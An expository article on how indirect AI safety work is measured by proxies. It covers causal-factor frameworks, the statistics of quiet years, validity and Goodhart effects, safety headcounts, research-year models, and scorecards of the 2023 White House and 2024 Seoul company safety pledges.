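# Proxy Metrics and External Scorecards for Indirect Contributions to AI Safety

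## What a diffuse contribution is and why it is measured by proxy

AI safety is the field of research and policy aimed at preventing artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including catastrophes that kill many people or leave humanity permanently worse off. Some of this work targets specific failures. For example, a researcher might find a trick that gets weapons advice out of a model, train the weakness away, and test again. Much of the rest is indirect, such as training new researchers, spreading norms, drafting standards, or pressing companies to publish policies and follow them. Such work makes a *diffuse contribution*, meaning that if it lowers risk, it does so by changing the conditions around AI development (culture, staffing, norms, incentives) rather than by fixing a specific failure.

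Nobody can observe the resulting drop in risk. Funders, researchers and critics therefore watch a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what they cannot measure directly. Common proxies are counts of people working in the field, pledges that companies have signed, results on safety tests, and *scorecards*. Any of these can improve while risk stays the same. A scorecard is a published rating of several companies by an outside body against a common list of criteria, called *indicators*. A typical indicator is whether a company has a *safety framework*, a published policy on how it will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models.

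### The case for indirect work

The main argument for taking diffuse contributions seriously comes from the engineering of dangerous systems. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) starts with how engineers used to explain accidents. Older methods look for a root cause, such as a component failure that sets off a chain of events ending in disaster. To prevent the disaster, an analyst works backward from it and breaks a link in the chain.

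Hendrycks and Mazeika object that this picture captures only linear causes. Large modern systems have feedback loops, several simultaneous causes, self-reinforcing processes, and behaviour that belongs to no single part. Safety in such a system is an "emergent property", meaning that it depends on the whole arrangement of machines, people, budgets and rules. Engineers call this arrangement a sociotechnical system.

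Suppose an operator at a chemical plant ignores an alarm and a tank overflows. The alarm had gone off falsely forty times that month, the maintenance crew was two people short, and the manager's bonus depended on output. Changing any one of these conditions might have prevented the overflow, though a root-cause analysis might stop at the operator or a faulty valve. If someone had prevented it by fixing the alarm the year before, or by arguing for a different bonus, they would have had no accident to point to as evidence of their contribution.

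So requiring every piece of safety research to show a direct link to some failure implies that causation is linear, and it excludes work whose effect is real but indirect. Hendrycks and Mazeika would rather have researchers discuss which contributing factors their work affects, and they name many. The table below lists the main ones. The last column, added here, gives something that a person outside the company might try to count for each factor.

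| Factor | How Hendrycks and Mazeika connect it to safety | Something countable |
|---|---|---|
| Safety culture | The attitudes and beliefs that a system's creators hold about safety | Answers to staff surveys |
| Safety team resources | Whether a safety team exists, its headcount, its computing power, its budget for data | Staff on the team; share of computing power |
| Incentive structure | Whether people gain from improving safety even when capabilities do not advance | Grants, prizes and promotions for safety work |
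| Competition and productivity pressure | Pressure leads teams to cut corners, ignore troubling signs or race | Days of testing before a release |
| Leadership epistemics | The awareness, prudence and wisdom of the people in charge | Public statements about risk |
| Cost of safety features | Cheap features are ones that future designers will include | Performance lost to a safeguard |
| Monitoring and inspection | Good tools reduce alarm fatigue; less inspection makes failures likelier | Audits; incident reports |
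| Social pressure, rules and regulations | They often address failures after the fact and reward safer behaviour | Signed pledges; laws in force |

They quote Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in complex systems, who regards culture as "the most important to fix if we want to prevent future accidents". Culture is also about the hardest entry in the table to count.

Diffuse contributions to AI safety resemble some causes in public health. Quitting smoking and economic growth both save lives, even though a doctor usually cannot prove that cigarettes caused one patient's cancer, and nobody can credit one child's survival to a country's economic growth. But epidemiologists established the link between smoking and cancer by comparing many smokers with many non-smokers, and there is no comparable sample of AI catastrophes.

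### What keeps an indirect claim honest

If evaluators don't require a direct link between a contribution and a failure, they may end up requiring no evidence at all, because people can claim that almost any activity improves a culture.

*What just happened?*, an essay whose author joined OpenAI in 2021, describes how this can go wrong. The future could unfold in many ways, and the past could have too, so it is easy to find some scenario in which one's preferred work helps. People with money, status or self-respect at stake then settle on the scenario that suits them. For example, some researchers used the "overhang" argument to defend speeding up AI progress, saying this would use up the easy gains early and make later progress slower and less dangerous. The essay calls a version of this argument in some sense unfalsifiable, because a defender can always construct a counterfactual worse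 than what happened.

The essay's other main case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers who wanted to align AI with human wishes did much of the early work on it. The technique was later used in ChatGPT, whose launch drew many billions of dollars into AI development, so the safety researchers may have sped up the thing they feared. Paul Christiano, one of the technique's developers, thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect without it. The essay's author finds that hard to believe, and cites an OpenAI test in which human raters preferred a model trained with the technique to one more than a hundred times larger trained without it. The test is decent evidence that the technique made models more pleasant to use, but it can't show how the industry would have developed without it.

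People acting in good faith can run a project that has users, citations and funding but achieves nothing or does harm, and never find out. Luc Brinkman, who runs the organisation Lens Academy, and others call this hidden failure in *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026). The post separates adoption, which is fairly easy to see, from effectiveness, which is not. Most proxies for diffuse contributions measure adoption. It is even uncertain whether the effect is good or bad. The post cites Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who thinks the odds that large-scale AI work does good are "worse than 51/49".

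Part of Hendrycks and Mazeika's reply is a questionnaire, the "X-Risk Sheet", on which researchers state which hazards or failures their work directly affects. If they claim an indirect effect, they must name the contributing factors. The sheet also requires a description of a way the work could hasten the danger. One completed sheet covers a method for training image classifiers to withstand deliberately corrupted inputs. Its entry for diffuse effects lists defence in depth (several layers of protection), the cost of safety features, monitoring tools that are harder to fool, and safety culture, the last because the work created a metric that others could pursue.

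They also want researchers to compare a method's effect on safety with its effect on general capabilities. A researcher reports the change in a safety metric and the change in ordinary performance, such as accuracy at recognising images. If both rose, the method may have made the model more capable without improving the balance between safety and capabilities.

This answers perhaps half of the objection. A critic can check a named factor, such as whether a safety team grew. But the completed sheet doesn't give the sizes of its effects, and the capabilities test suits a new training method far better than a fellowship programme or a pledge. To argue that improving a factor lowers risk, Hendrycks and Mazeika rely on other industries, where these ideas have long held up. That is reasonable, but aviation and chemical engineering learned from long series of accidents, and people were still alive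 to investigate each one.

### What quiet years can prove

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens helps very little, and a short calculation shows how little. Suppose two people disagree about whether diffuse work has halved the danger. One thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is a constant 1% a year. The other thinks it is a constant 0.5%. A year without catastrophe has a probability of 0.99 on the higher figure and 0.995 on the lower one. For ten such years in a row:

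0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 and 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.951, a ratio of about 1.05 to 1.

A decade of peace therefore favours the lower figure by only 1.05 to 1. Somebody who began at even odds should end up about 51% confident that the work had halved the risk. To reach odds of 10 to 1, the number of quiet years must be

ln 10 ÷ ln(0.995 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 457.

The wait is shorter when the risks are higher, but still too long to be useful. If the dispute is between 10% a year and 5%, ten years without a catastrophe give odds of about 1.7 to 1 in favor of the lower estimate, and reaching 10 to 1 takes about 43 years. A catastrophe wouldn't settle the dispute either. In any given year it is twice as likely at 1% as at 0.5%, so if one happened, it would shift the odds toward the higher estimate by only two to one.

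The discussion so far makes the outcome test look better than it is by assuming that the annual risk stays constant, when in fact the models change every year. Suppose diffuse work halves the risk at any given level of capability, while growing capabilities double it. The annual risk then stays the same, and the work appears to have done nothing even though it prevented half of the danger. Growing capabilities could also reduce the risk, since, as Hendrycks and Mazeika point out, a more intelligent model may avoid more failures, although it may also do more damage.

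To credit the work with any effect, an evaluator also needs to know the counterfactual, which is how the risk would have developed without the work, but can observe only what happened with it. A training programme could admit applicants by lottery and compare the later careers of those admitted and those rejected, but nobody can run that experiment on the AI industry as a whole.

### The chain under every proxy

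Evaluators therefore look at something earlier and easier to see, and hope that it leads to the outcome. Every proxy for a diffuse contribution relies on some version of this chain:

**activity → company practice → hazard → catastrophe**

The activity might be a course for new researchers or a campaign for better company policies. Company practice is what developers do as a result, such as how long they test, whom they hire, and what they decline to release. Hendrycks and Mazeika define a hazard as a source of danger with the potential to harm. A model that can help somebody make a biological weapon is one example. Whether a hazard turns into a catastrophe also depends on other factors, so they write risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, where the multiplication signs mean only that the three interact. Keeping a dangerous model on an isolated computer instead of the open internet, for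 example, greatly reduces exposure but leaves the hazard unchanged.

Proxies sit at different points along the chain. A headcount records activity. A pledge is a promise about company practice, and a scorecard is meant to rate that practice, usually from what companies disclose. Safety tests on models are meant to measure the hazard. The earlier a proxy sits in the chain, the more links have to hold for it to be evidence about catastrophe.

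It is easy to underestimate how much correlation is lost between an activity and the risk of catastrophe. In the simplest case, every relation is linear and each stage depends only on the one before it, so the correlations multiply. Nobody has measured the real correlations, but if each of the three links had a correlation of 0.7, which would be high for social science, the correlation between the activity and the risk would be 0.7³, or about 0.34. If the proxy also correlated at 0.7 with the activity, its correlation with the risk would be about 0.24.

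A defender of the systems view could fairly object that this chain is the kind of straight line Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against, because influence also runs backward. Companies change their behavior after a frightening incident, and a regulator may relax after seeing a flattering score. But anyone who offers a headcount or a rating as evidence of lower risk has already assumed this chain, even if they never spell it out.

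### Three kinds of validity

Psychologists faced a similar problem long before AI, because personality cannot be observed directly either. They developed the idea of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes as a way to judge whether a test measures what it is intended to measure. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied the idea to computer systems and warned that validity is always a matter of degree. Three of the kinds of validity they describe are the most relevant to proxies for AI safety.

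*Content validity* is the extent to which a measure covers everything it should and nothing else. Jacobs and Wallach discuss software that American health programmes used to choose patients for extra care. The programmes wanted the patients with the greatest needs, and the software used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. But cost depends on access to care as well as need, and Black patients had very different costs from white patients with the same needs. In one system that Obermeyer and colleagues examined, only 18% of the patients chosen for extra help were Black. For a scorecard, the question is whether its indicators cover the practices that matter, such as how well a company guards its models against theft, and whether a company can earn some points through good writing alone.

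*Convergent validity* is whether separate measures of the same thing agree. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of Sarah Wysocki, a teacher who got a low score from a statistical model of her pupils' test results, although her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents all thought her excellent. Such disagreement is a reason to doubt the score. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measures may share a flaw. Two tools for predicting reoffending will tend to agree if both treat arrests as a record of crimes, and both will miss the crimes that led to no arrest. Similarly, two scorecards that draw on the same company documents will tend to agree, and both will miss what those documents omit.

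*Predictive validity* is whether a measure predicts the outcome it should track. Jacobs and Wallach require the test to use something that did not go into the measure. Obermeyer and colleagues tested the health software this way by comparing its cost predictions with patients' actual health, and found that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not similarly healthy. They could do this because they could look up how ill the patients were. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) notes that abstract concepts have no directly observable and universally accepted scores to check against, and for AI catastrophe there is no record of outcomes at all. The nearest substitutes are events that happen often enough to count, such as security breaches and broken promises, but using them assumes that they share their causes with catastrophes.

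### How acting on a proxy spoils it

A measure may pass all three checks while people only observe it, then fail once they start to use it. A *Goodhart effect*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the weakening of the link between a proxy and its target once people select or act on the proxy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, all of which can affect scorecards.

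The *regressional* mechanism needs no bad behaviour from anyone. Whoever selects for a high score also selects for error in the company's favour, so a funder who backs the top-rated company is partly backing luck. The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple model. Let a company's score be its true practice plus an independent error, both normally distributed, with the same variance, and measure everything from the average. The expected true practice is then

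score × variance of practice ÷ (variance of practice + variance of error) = score × ½.

If a scorecard's error has the same variance as the practice it measures, a company that scores two points above average is, on the best estimate, only one point above average in practice, and the other point is error. Such a scorecard is still reasonably good, since its scores correlate with true practice at about 0.71. If the error had three times the variance of the practice, the best estimate for the same company would be only half a point above average.

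The ranking of the companies stays the same, since a higher score still means a higher expected level of practice. A second scorecard of the same quality also helps, provided its errors are independent of the first one's. For a company two points above average on both, the best estimate rises from 1 to about 1.33 points above average. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on how a reasoning agent can work inside the world it reasons about, treats this mechanism as the easiest of the four to beat, because Bayesian reasoning will correct for it. Its example, picking basketball players by height, is simpler than this case. The correction requires knowing how large the errors are, and somebody would have to compare scores with the companies' true practice to learn that.

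The distribution of the errors also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same goal-plus-error model and finds only a very weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. But when the errors follow a power law, which occasionally produces enormous ones, and their tail is thicker than the goal's, then among the highest scores, a higher score goes with a lower true value. This result does not carry over directly to a scorecard with a fixed maximum, because its errors cannot be unlimited in size. The milder practical worry is that a single large misjudgement could put a company at the top.

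Manheim and Garrabrant's *extremal* mechanism occurs when a proxy reaches values far outside the range in which people observed its relationship to the goal. For example, longer risk reports may go with more careful testing among ordinary companies, but the company with the longest report may have taken its testers off testing to write it.

In the *causal* mechanism, the person relying on the proxy raises it without advancing the goal. For example, a teacher can raise students' grades by changing them, without teaching the students anything. Similarly, suppose careful companies tend to publish safety frameworks, and a campaigner notices this and persuades a careless company to publish one. The company's score rises, but the company is still careless. This may be the most important of the four mechanisms for diffuse contributions, because the purpose of such work is to change conditions that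 happened to accompany safety in the past.

The *adversarial* mechanism involves another party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant connect it with Campbell's law, which says that the more people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. They also retell the possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, which encouraged people to breed them. A company can respond to a scorecard by studying the indicators and adding the sentences that earn points, without changing what its laboratories do. This is *gaming*, which means deliberately raising a score without improving what the score stands for. The publisher can make gaming harder by keeping some indicators secret until the ratings come out, but then a company that sincerely wants to improve does not know what to work on.

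## Counting the people who work on AI safety

The simplest proxy for the growth of AI safety is the number of people who work on it. Training programmes and career advisers try to raise this number directly, so it is often the first evidence they can offer a funder. Such counts usually use *full-time equivalents* (FTEs). One FTE is the work of one full-time person, or of several part-timers whose hours add up to full time.

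### The 2025 count

Stephen McAleese published the most detailed public count in September 2025. He listed 70 organisations doing technical work, such as testing models or studying their inner workings, and 49 doing non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy. Three of the technical organisations had closed. The remaining 67 had 604 full-time equivalents and the non-technical ones had 500, for a total of about 1,100. In 2022 he had estimated that about 400 people worked on AI safety, 300 of them in technical work.

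He found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites. For each one, he checked the team page, LinkedIn and who had produced its publications, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. For the big AI companies, he relied partly on their research agendas. He estimated 40 technical FTEs for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind, 15 for OpenAI and 50 for the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Most of the other entries are below 20.

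McAleese also fitted a curve to the technical FTEs from 2010 to 2025, which gave growth of 21% a year. His totals rose from 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or about 40% a year. Part of that increase comes from organisations that he included in 2025 but had left out in 2022. The curve understates growth for a different reason.

### What readers found wrong with it

McAleese used each organisation's 2025 size for every year since its founding. DeepMind opened in 2010, so his data show 30 safety researchers there in 2010. The curve therefore rises only when a new organisation opens and doesn't show growth within existing ones.

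A reader who was around the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people were doing this kind of research then. McAleese's data showed about 50, which he agreed was too high. Starting from 30 people instead of 50 raises the average growth rate needed to reach 604 in ten years from 28% to 35% a year.

Another reader noticed that the estimates for past years keep going up. In 2022 McAleese estimated that the field had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but in 2025 he put the 2016 figure at more than 100. Perhaps each new count includes people who had been working for years without being noticed. If so, the reader estimated, the true number could be 50% to 100% higher than the 2025 figure, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. But some of the revision comes from a change of method. In 2022 McAleese assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily to its current size,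 which gave lower figures for the early years.

People who knew particular organisations also disputed their entries. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated its technical staff at 18 FTEs, rather than McAleese's 10, and pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought McAleese's count of 25 people there was too high, because perhaps a quarter of them worked on the relevant kind of governance. The technical list also included one organisation twice.

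Company staff are especially hard to classify, since the same engineer might work on both a model's honesty and its coding ability, mostly the latter. Many academics also study safety problems without calling themselves safety researchers. McAleese accepted that he had counted the people who work at AI safety organisations, and that the field is larger. Using a wider definition, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours puts the number at "several thousand people", according to the wiki page *Safety Research & Resources*.

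A recount for 2026 would have to decide how to count trainees. In late April 2026, someone who recruits and trains people for the field reviewed the published material on hiring and found no reliable total for the year. The reviewer expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships during 2026, about twice McAleese's figure for the entire field. If each fellowship lasted three months, the fellows would add 500 to 625 FTEs, but most of those would drop out of the count when the fellowships ended unless the fellows found jobs in the field.

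### Compared with how many others?

At 21% a year, the field doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln 1.21 ≈ 3.6 years. That sounds healthy until one asks how fast the rest of the industry is growing. One of McAleese's readers, noting that OpenAI had gone from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, guessed that the number of people working on AI capabilities was rising by 30% to 40% a year. Taking 35%, the ratio of safety staff to capabilities staff changes each year by a factor of

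1.21 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.90,

which is a fall of about 10%. After five years there would be 2.6 times as many safety staff, but the ratio would have dropped by 42%.

This calculation depends on two uncertain growth rates. If only 30 people worked on safety in 2015, safety staff also grew by about 35% a year, and the ratio hasn't fallen. The public data are too poor to show whether safety is falling behind.

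Whether the ratio matters depends on the work. If a researcher publishes a way to detect when a model is lying, every company can use it, and inventing it takes no more people in a large industry than in a small one. But testing each new model before release requires more testers as the number of models grows.

The best-known figures for safety staffing inside AI companies are a "rough estimate" from a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary on a news site, gives her numbers as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. The counts range from roughly 200 people at OpenAI to a reported two or three at xAI. It is unclear which jobs were included, since alignment research, attacking models to find their weaknesses, removing abusive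 content and lobbying could all count as safety work.

For the same four companies as Olson, McAleese counted 85 technical FTEs, or 105 including the governance staff he listed at OpenAI and DeepMind. Olson's total, six months later, is more than three times as high, and for OpenAI alone Olson counted about 200 people to McAleese's 25. Hiring could explain some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from different definitions. Using McAleese's figure for one year and Olson's for the next would therefore probably exaggerate the growth in staff.

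Safety staff as a share of total staff is also a weak measure because most employees of an AI company do not build models. Tetley (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 people to about 8,000 by the end of 2026. If it kept 200 safety staff, their share would fall from 4.4% to 2.5%. But *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that sales and related roles made up 28% of OpenAI's open positions in early March 2026, and research only 7%. If hiring followed those proportions, 3,500 new employees would include about 980 in sales and 245 in research. Job postings are a rough guide to hiring, since one posting can lead to ten hires or none. Still, a company could halve its safety share by hiring sales staff, without changing its ratio of safety to capabilities researchers.

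### Counting research years

A headcount gives the same weight to a professor who runs a laboratory and a student in the first week of a fellowship. The Center for AI Safety, an American research and field-building organisation, tried to fix this with the *quality-adjusted research year* (QARY). One QARY is a year of work (2,000 hours) by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning. The work must be done now, at the scientist's peak productivity, and on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models withstand deliberately misleading inputs.

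Other work counts for more or less than this standard year. The model values a professor's time at 10 times a scientist's, and an engineer's or doctoral student's at a tenth. For each participant in a programme, it computes

QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI) dt

over a career of up to 60 years. The benefit of the programme is this figure with the programme minus the figure without it.

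The Center's simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work from year 2 to year 60, giving an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. The Center assumes that without the programme they would do research irrelevant to safety and produce no QARYs. The programme is therefore worth 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars.

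The table gives some of the results for more realistic cases.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for secondary-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting hidden backdoors in models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
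| Safety social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Paying a talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

In the model, a social event is about 170 times as cost-effective as paying a scientist to do the research. The event costs about $15 per guest, and many of the guests are professors. The estimate is based on the assumption that attending shifts each guest's later research very slightly towards topics that the Center considers relevant. Over hundreds of careers, those shifts add up to 150 research years. The total would be zero if attending didn't change the guests' research.

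The estimates therefore depend almost entirely on the assumed counterfactual. The Center's staff based their assumptions on surveys of practitioners and their own judgement, and describe them as first-pass guesses. The row for the scientist also relies on the strong assumption that, without the money, the scientist would have worked on something irrelevant to safety. Funding a scientist who would have done the same research on another grant adds no QARYs.

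The choice of discount rate matters almost as much. The model treats research as losing 20% of its value with each year of delay, because early researchers can shape a small field. One research year today is then worth about six research years eight years from now. Someone who expects later research to be more useful, because better models will be available to study, might assume that its value rises 20% a year instead. A research year today would then be worth only 0.23 of one eight years from now. Adjusting for discounting, productivity and people leaving the field reduced the Atlas Fellowship's estimated benefit from 3,100 QARYs to 43.

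The model still improves on a bare headcount, because its users have to write down what they think would have happened otherwise. But it counts only research, so a lobbyist who got a good law passed would score zero.

### What graduates do next

Training programmes can at least check where their graduates went. In 2024, MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with mentors, surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 78% of respondents were doing alignment research, either in a job or independently, and only about 1% were working on capabilities.

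But only 72 of about 157 alumni (46%) replied. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others worked in alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. People with a good job to report may have been more likely to reply. Another MATS survey in 2025 got 123 replies. Its analysis describes the respondents as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and treats their opinions about what the programme did for them as subjective.

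Even a perfect survey would not show what the graduates would have done without the programme. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and people who can pass that selection might well have entered the field anyway.

The organisers of one AI safety course did more than most to separate these effects. Of their 342 alumni, 123 were working roughly full-time in the field, and 105 of those had not been doing so before the course. Only 20 of the 105 had originally expressed no interest in such a career, and the organisers believed that most of them would not have entered the field without the course. The other 85 already wanted to work on AI safety, and the course, by their own account, helped them get there sooner.

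Getting someone into a job sooner has some value, but much less than adding a researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field. If the course brought each of those 85 people in six months earlier, it added a one-time total of about 42 years of work and did not change the field's eventual size. The headline figure of 123 is more than six times the number of people whose careers the course may have redirected.

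A selective programme that won't admit people by lottery could still get better evidence with little extra effort by comparing the applicants it barely admitted with those it barely rejected. The two groups should be fairly similar, particularly if reviewers had little time for each application. If 70% of the first group and 60% of the second were working in AI safety three years later, the programme could reasonably claim credit for the ten-point difference rather than the full 70%.

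### Counting papers

Publications are easier to count than people. One analyst collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index, and used an AI model to classify each by its title as safety work or not. The safety share was rising at OpenAI and, more slowly, at DeepMind. The biggest surprise was that it was falling at Anthropic.

Readers quickly explained at least part of it. Anthropic puts much of its safety research on a separate website, which the analyst had not searched. DeepMind publishes a great deal of natural science, which makes its safety share look small next to that of a company that publishes only on language models. All three companies also keep most of their research on improving language models private, so the denominator leaves out most of the work it should include. A company could therefore raise its safety share just by publishing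 less of its other research.

Counting papers means assuming that each one adds a unit of research that would not otherwise exist. Sometimes another group would have published the same result a month later. In the MATS survey, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. As with the course, some of the apparent extra output would have been published later anyway.

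### From more people to less risk

There is no direct evidence that adding people to AI safety has lowered the risk of catastrophe, so people usually compare the field with other large efforts instead. The Apollo programme employed roughly 400,000 people, while Newton worked out the law of gravitation alone. McAleese looked at several technical projects between these extremes and concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can solve a major problem. That may be right, but projects are included in such lists because they succeeded. Estimating how much a few thousand people improve the odds would also require looking at failed projects of that size, which these lists rarely include.

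The amount of good research will also probably grow more slowly than the headcount. Interviews with hiring managers in 2026 found that experienced researchers were scarce, so organisations wanted juniors who could work with little supervision. If a field has enough mentors for 300 newcomers and recruits 600, the headcount rises by 600, but the amount of good research may hardly change.

Where people work also matters. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) explained his move to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. He argues that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. His move doesn't change the number of people in the field, although he evidently thinks the move matters. Some critics believe that company safety teams do net harm by helping their employers attract idealistic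 engineers and avoid stricter rules. If they are right, some of the people counted should be subtracted from the total instead of added to it.

The best argument for headcounts is that we can tell from a low number that some work isn't being done. Suppose testing a new model properly takes ten people two months, and a company releases a model every two months. It then needs ten testers year-round. A company with three safety staff can't be doing that testing, however skilled they are, while a company with thirty may or may not be. The same reasoning applies to the whole field, where a danger that nobody studies is a gap. McAleese's technical list has only 21 FTEs under AI security, though he assigned each organisation to one category, which put all 40 of Anthropic's people under interpretability.

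Relabelling can defeat even this modest check. If a company with 4,500 employees, 200 of whom work on safety, moves 150 content moderators and fraud investigators into a new "safety and trust" division, its safety share rises from 4.4% to 7.8% although everyone's tasks stay the same. Researchers can also relabel themselves. McAleese found 45 people with the label "AI governance" on their Google Scholar profiles in 2022 and over 300 in 2025, and took this as evidence of growth. Some of the increase surely was growth, but adding the label takes a minute, and people have more reason to add it when a field becomes fashionable or well funded. A count by task is harder to inflate this way. Asking a company how many people tested its last model, and for how many weeks, would reveal more than asking for the size of its safety team.

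## Safety pledges that companies signed, kept and weakened

A pledge is closer to company practice than a headcount is. People who want to spread safety norms often persuade companies to sign pledges, then cite the list of signatories as evidence of success. Two sets of pledges are old enough to check whether companies kept them. The White House collected one in 2023, and the British and South Korean governments announced the other at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

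### The White House commitments

Seven AI companies agreed to eight voluntary White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models in search of weaknesses (*red-teaming*), share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The White House set up no system to check whether the companies kept these promises.

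In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the pledge, and searched the companies' public documents up to the end of 2024. A company scored one on an indicator if its documents showed it had done what the phrase described, and zero otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole group settled the disagreements.

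The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, or four indicators. Scores varied just as much between commitments as between companies.

| Commitment | Average score | What earned or cost points |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | Companies that make neither got full marks |
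| Public reporting | 64% | Every company reported what its models can do |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Information sharing | 53% | Every company got a point for belonging to a government consortium |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all the listed risks |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
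| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

For the last row, Wang and colleagues give 17% in their summary but 23% in their results, though security is the weakest commitment at either figure. The whole difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which they name among the eleven companies that scored zero but give full marks in their detailed scores. The companies earned 8 of the 48 available points (17%) if Palantir scored zero, and 11 (23%) if it got full marks, in which case only ten companies scored zero.

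The score in the top row is too high because half of the 16 companies don't make audio or image models and got credit for keeping that promise despite having nothing to mark. Excluding that credit lowers the overall average from 53% to 50%.

Vague wording also made the pledges hard to score. Companies had promised things like "protecting children" without defining them. Meta got the point for that pledge by working with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The two researchers initially agreed on 76% of the scores, but two people assigning points at random at the same overall rate would agree about half the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

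### What a zero means

A zero means the researchers found no public document showing that the company had kept that part of the pledge, though the company may still have acted on it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence, and they have a decent reason to keep the details of their security private, since those details would help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so Wang and colleagues think the others could disclose more.

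The researchers used only what companies had published about themselves, and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because it gives each company control over its own score. It also makes the score easy to game. Meta scored 67% overall and zero on weight security. Publishing a convincing page covering the three security indicators would raise its overall score to 77%, level with Google's, regardless of how well it actually guarded its weights.

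A score of one can also mislead. The automated part of the search covered company actions since the beginning of 2023, six months before the first companies signed and eighteen months before Apple did, so some of the credited actions may be older than the pledge. Others would have happened anyway. For example, every company reports its models' capabilities to sell them.

The study measures how much of their pledge companies can document keeping, but not how much the pledge changed their behavior. Measuring that effect would require scoring both signatories and similar companies that never signed, before and after July 2023. If signatories' scores rose from 40% to 53%, for example, while non-signatories' rose from 35% to 45%, we could attribute about three percentage points of the signatories' gain to the pledge.

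Wang and colleagues compare signatories only with one another. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other signatories. The researchers suspect that the commitments already fitted the first group's business better. That seems right, because the first group included most of the largest model developers, which had more to report on every subject.

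### The Seoul commitments

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) began with 16 signatories. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China.

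These companies made a more specific promise than the White House signatories had. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to name thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, describe how the company would stay below them, and set out what it would do if a model crossed one. The signatories also accepted a *pause commitment*, a promise that "in the extreme" they would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it reached set danger thresholds without adequate safeguards.

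Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, counted twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), and METR's public list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, has the same total. Two of the twelve are from Magic and Nvidia, which were among four companies that joined the pledge later, so only ten of the original 16 signatories had published a framework.

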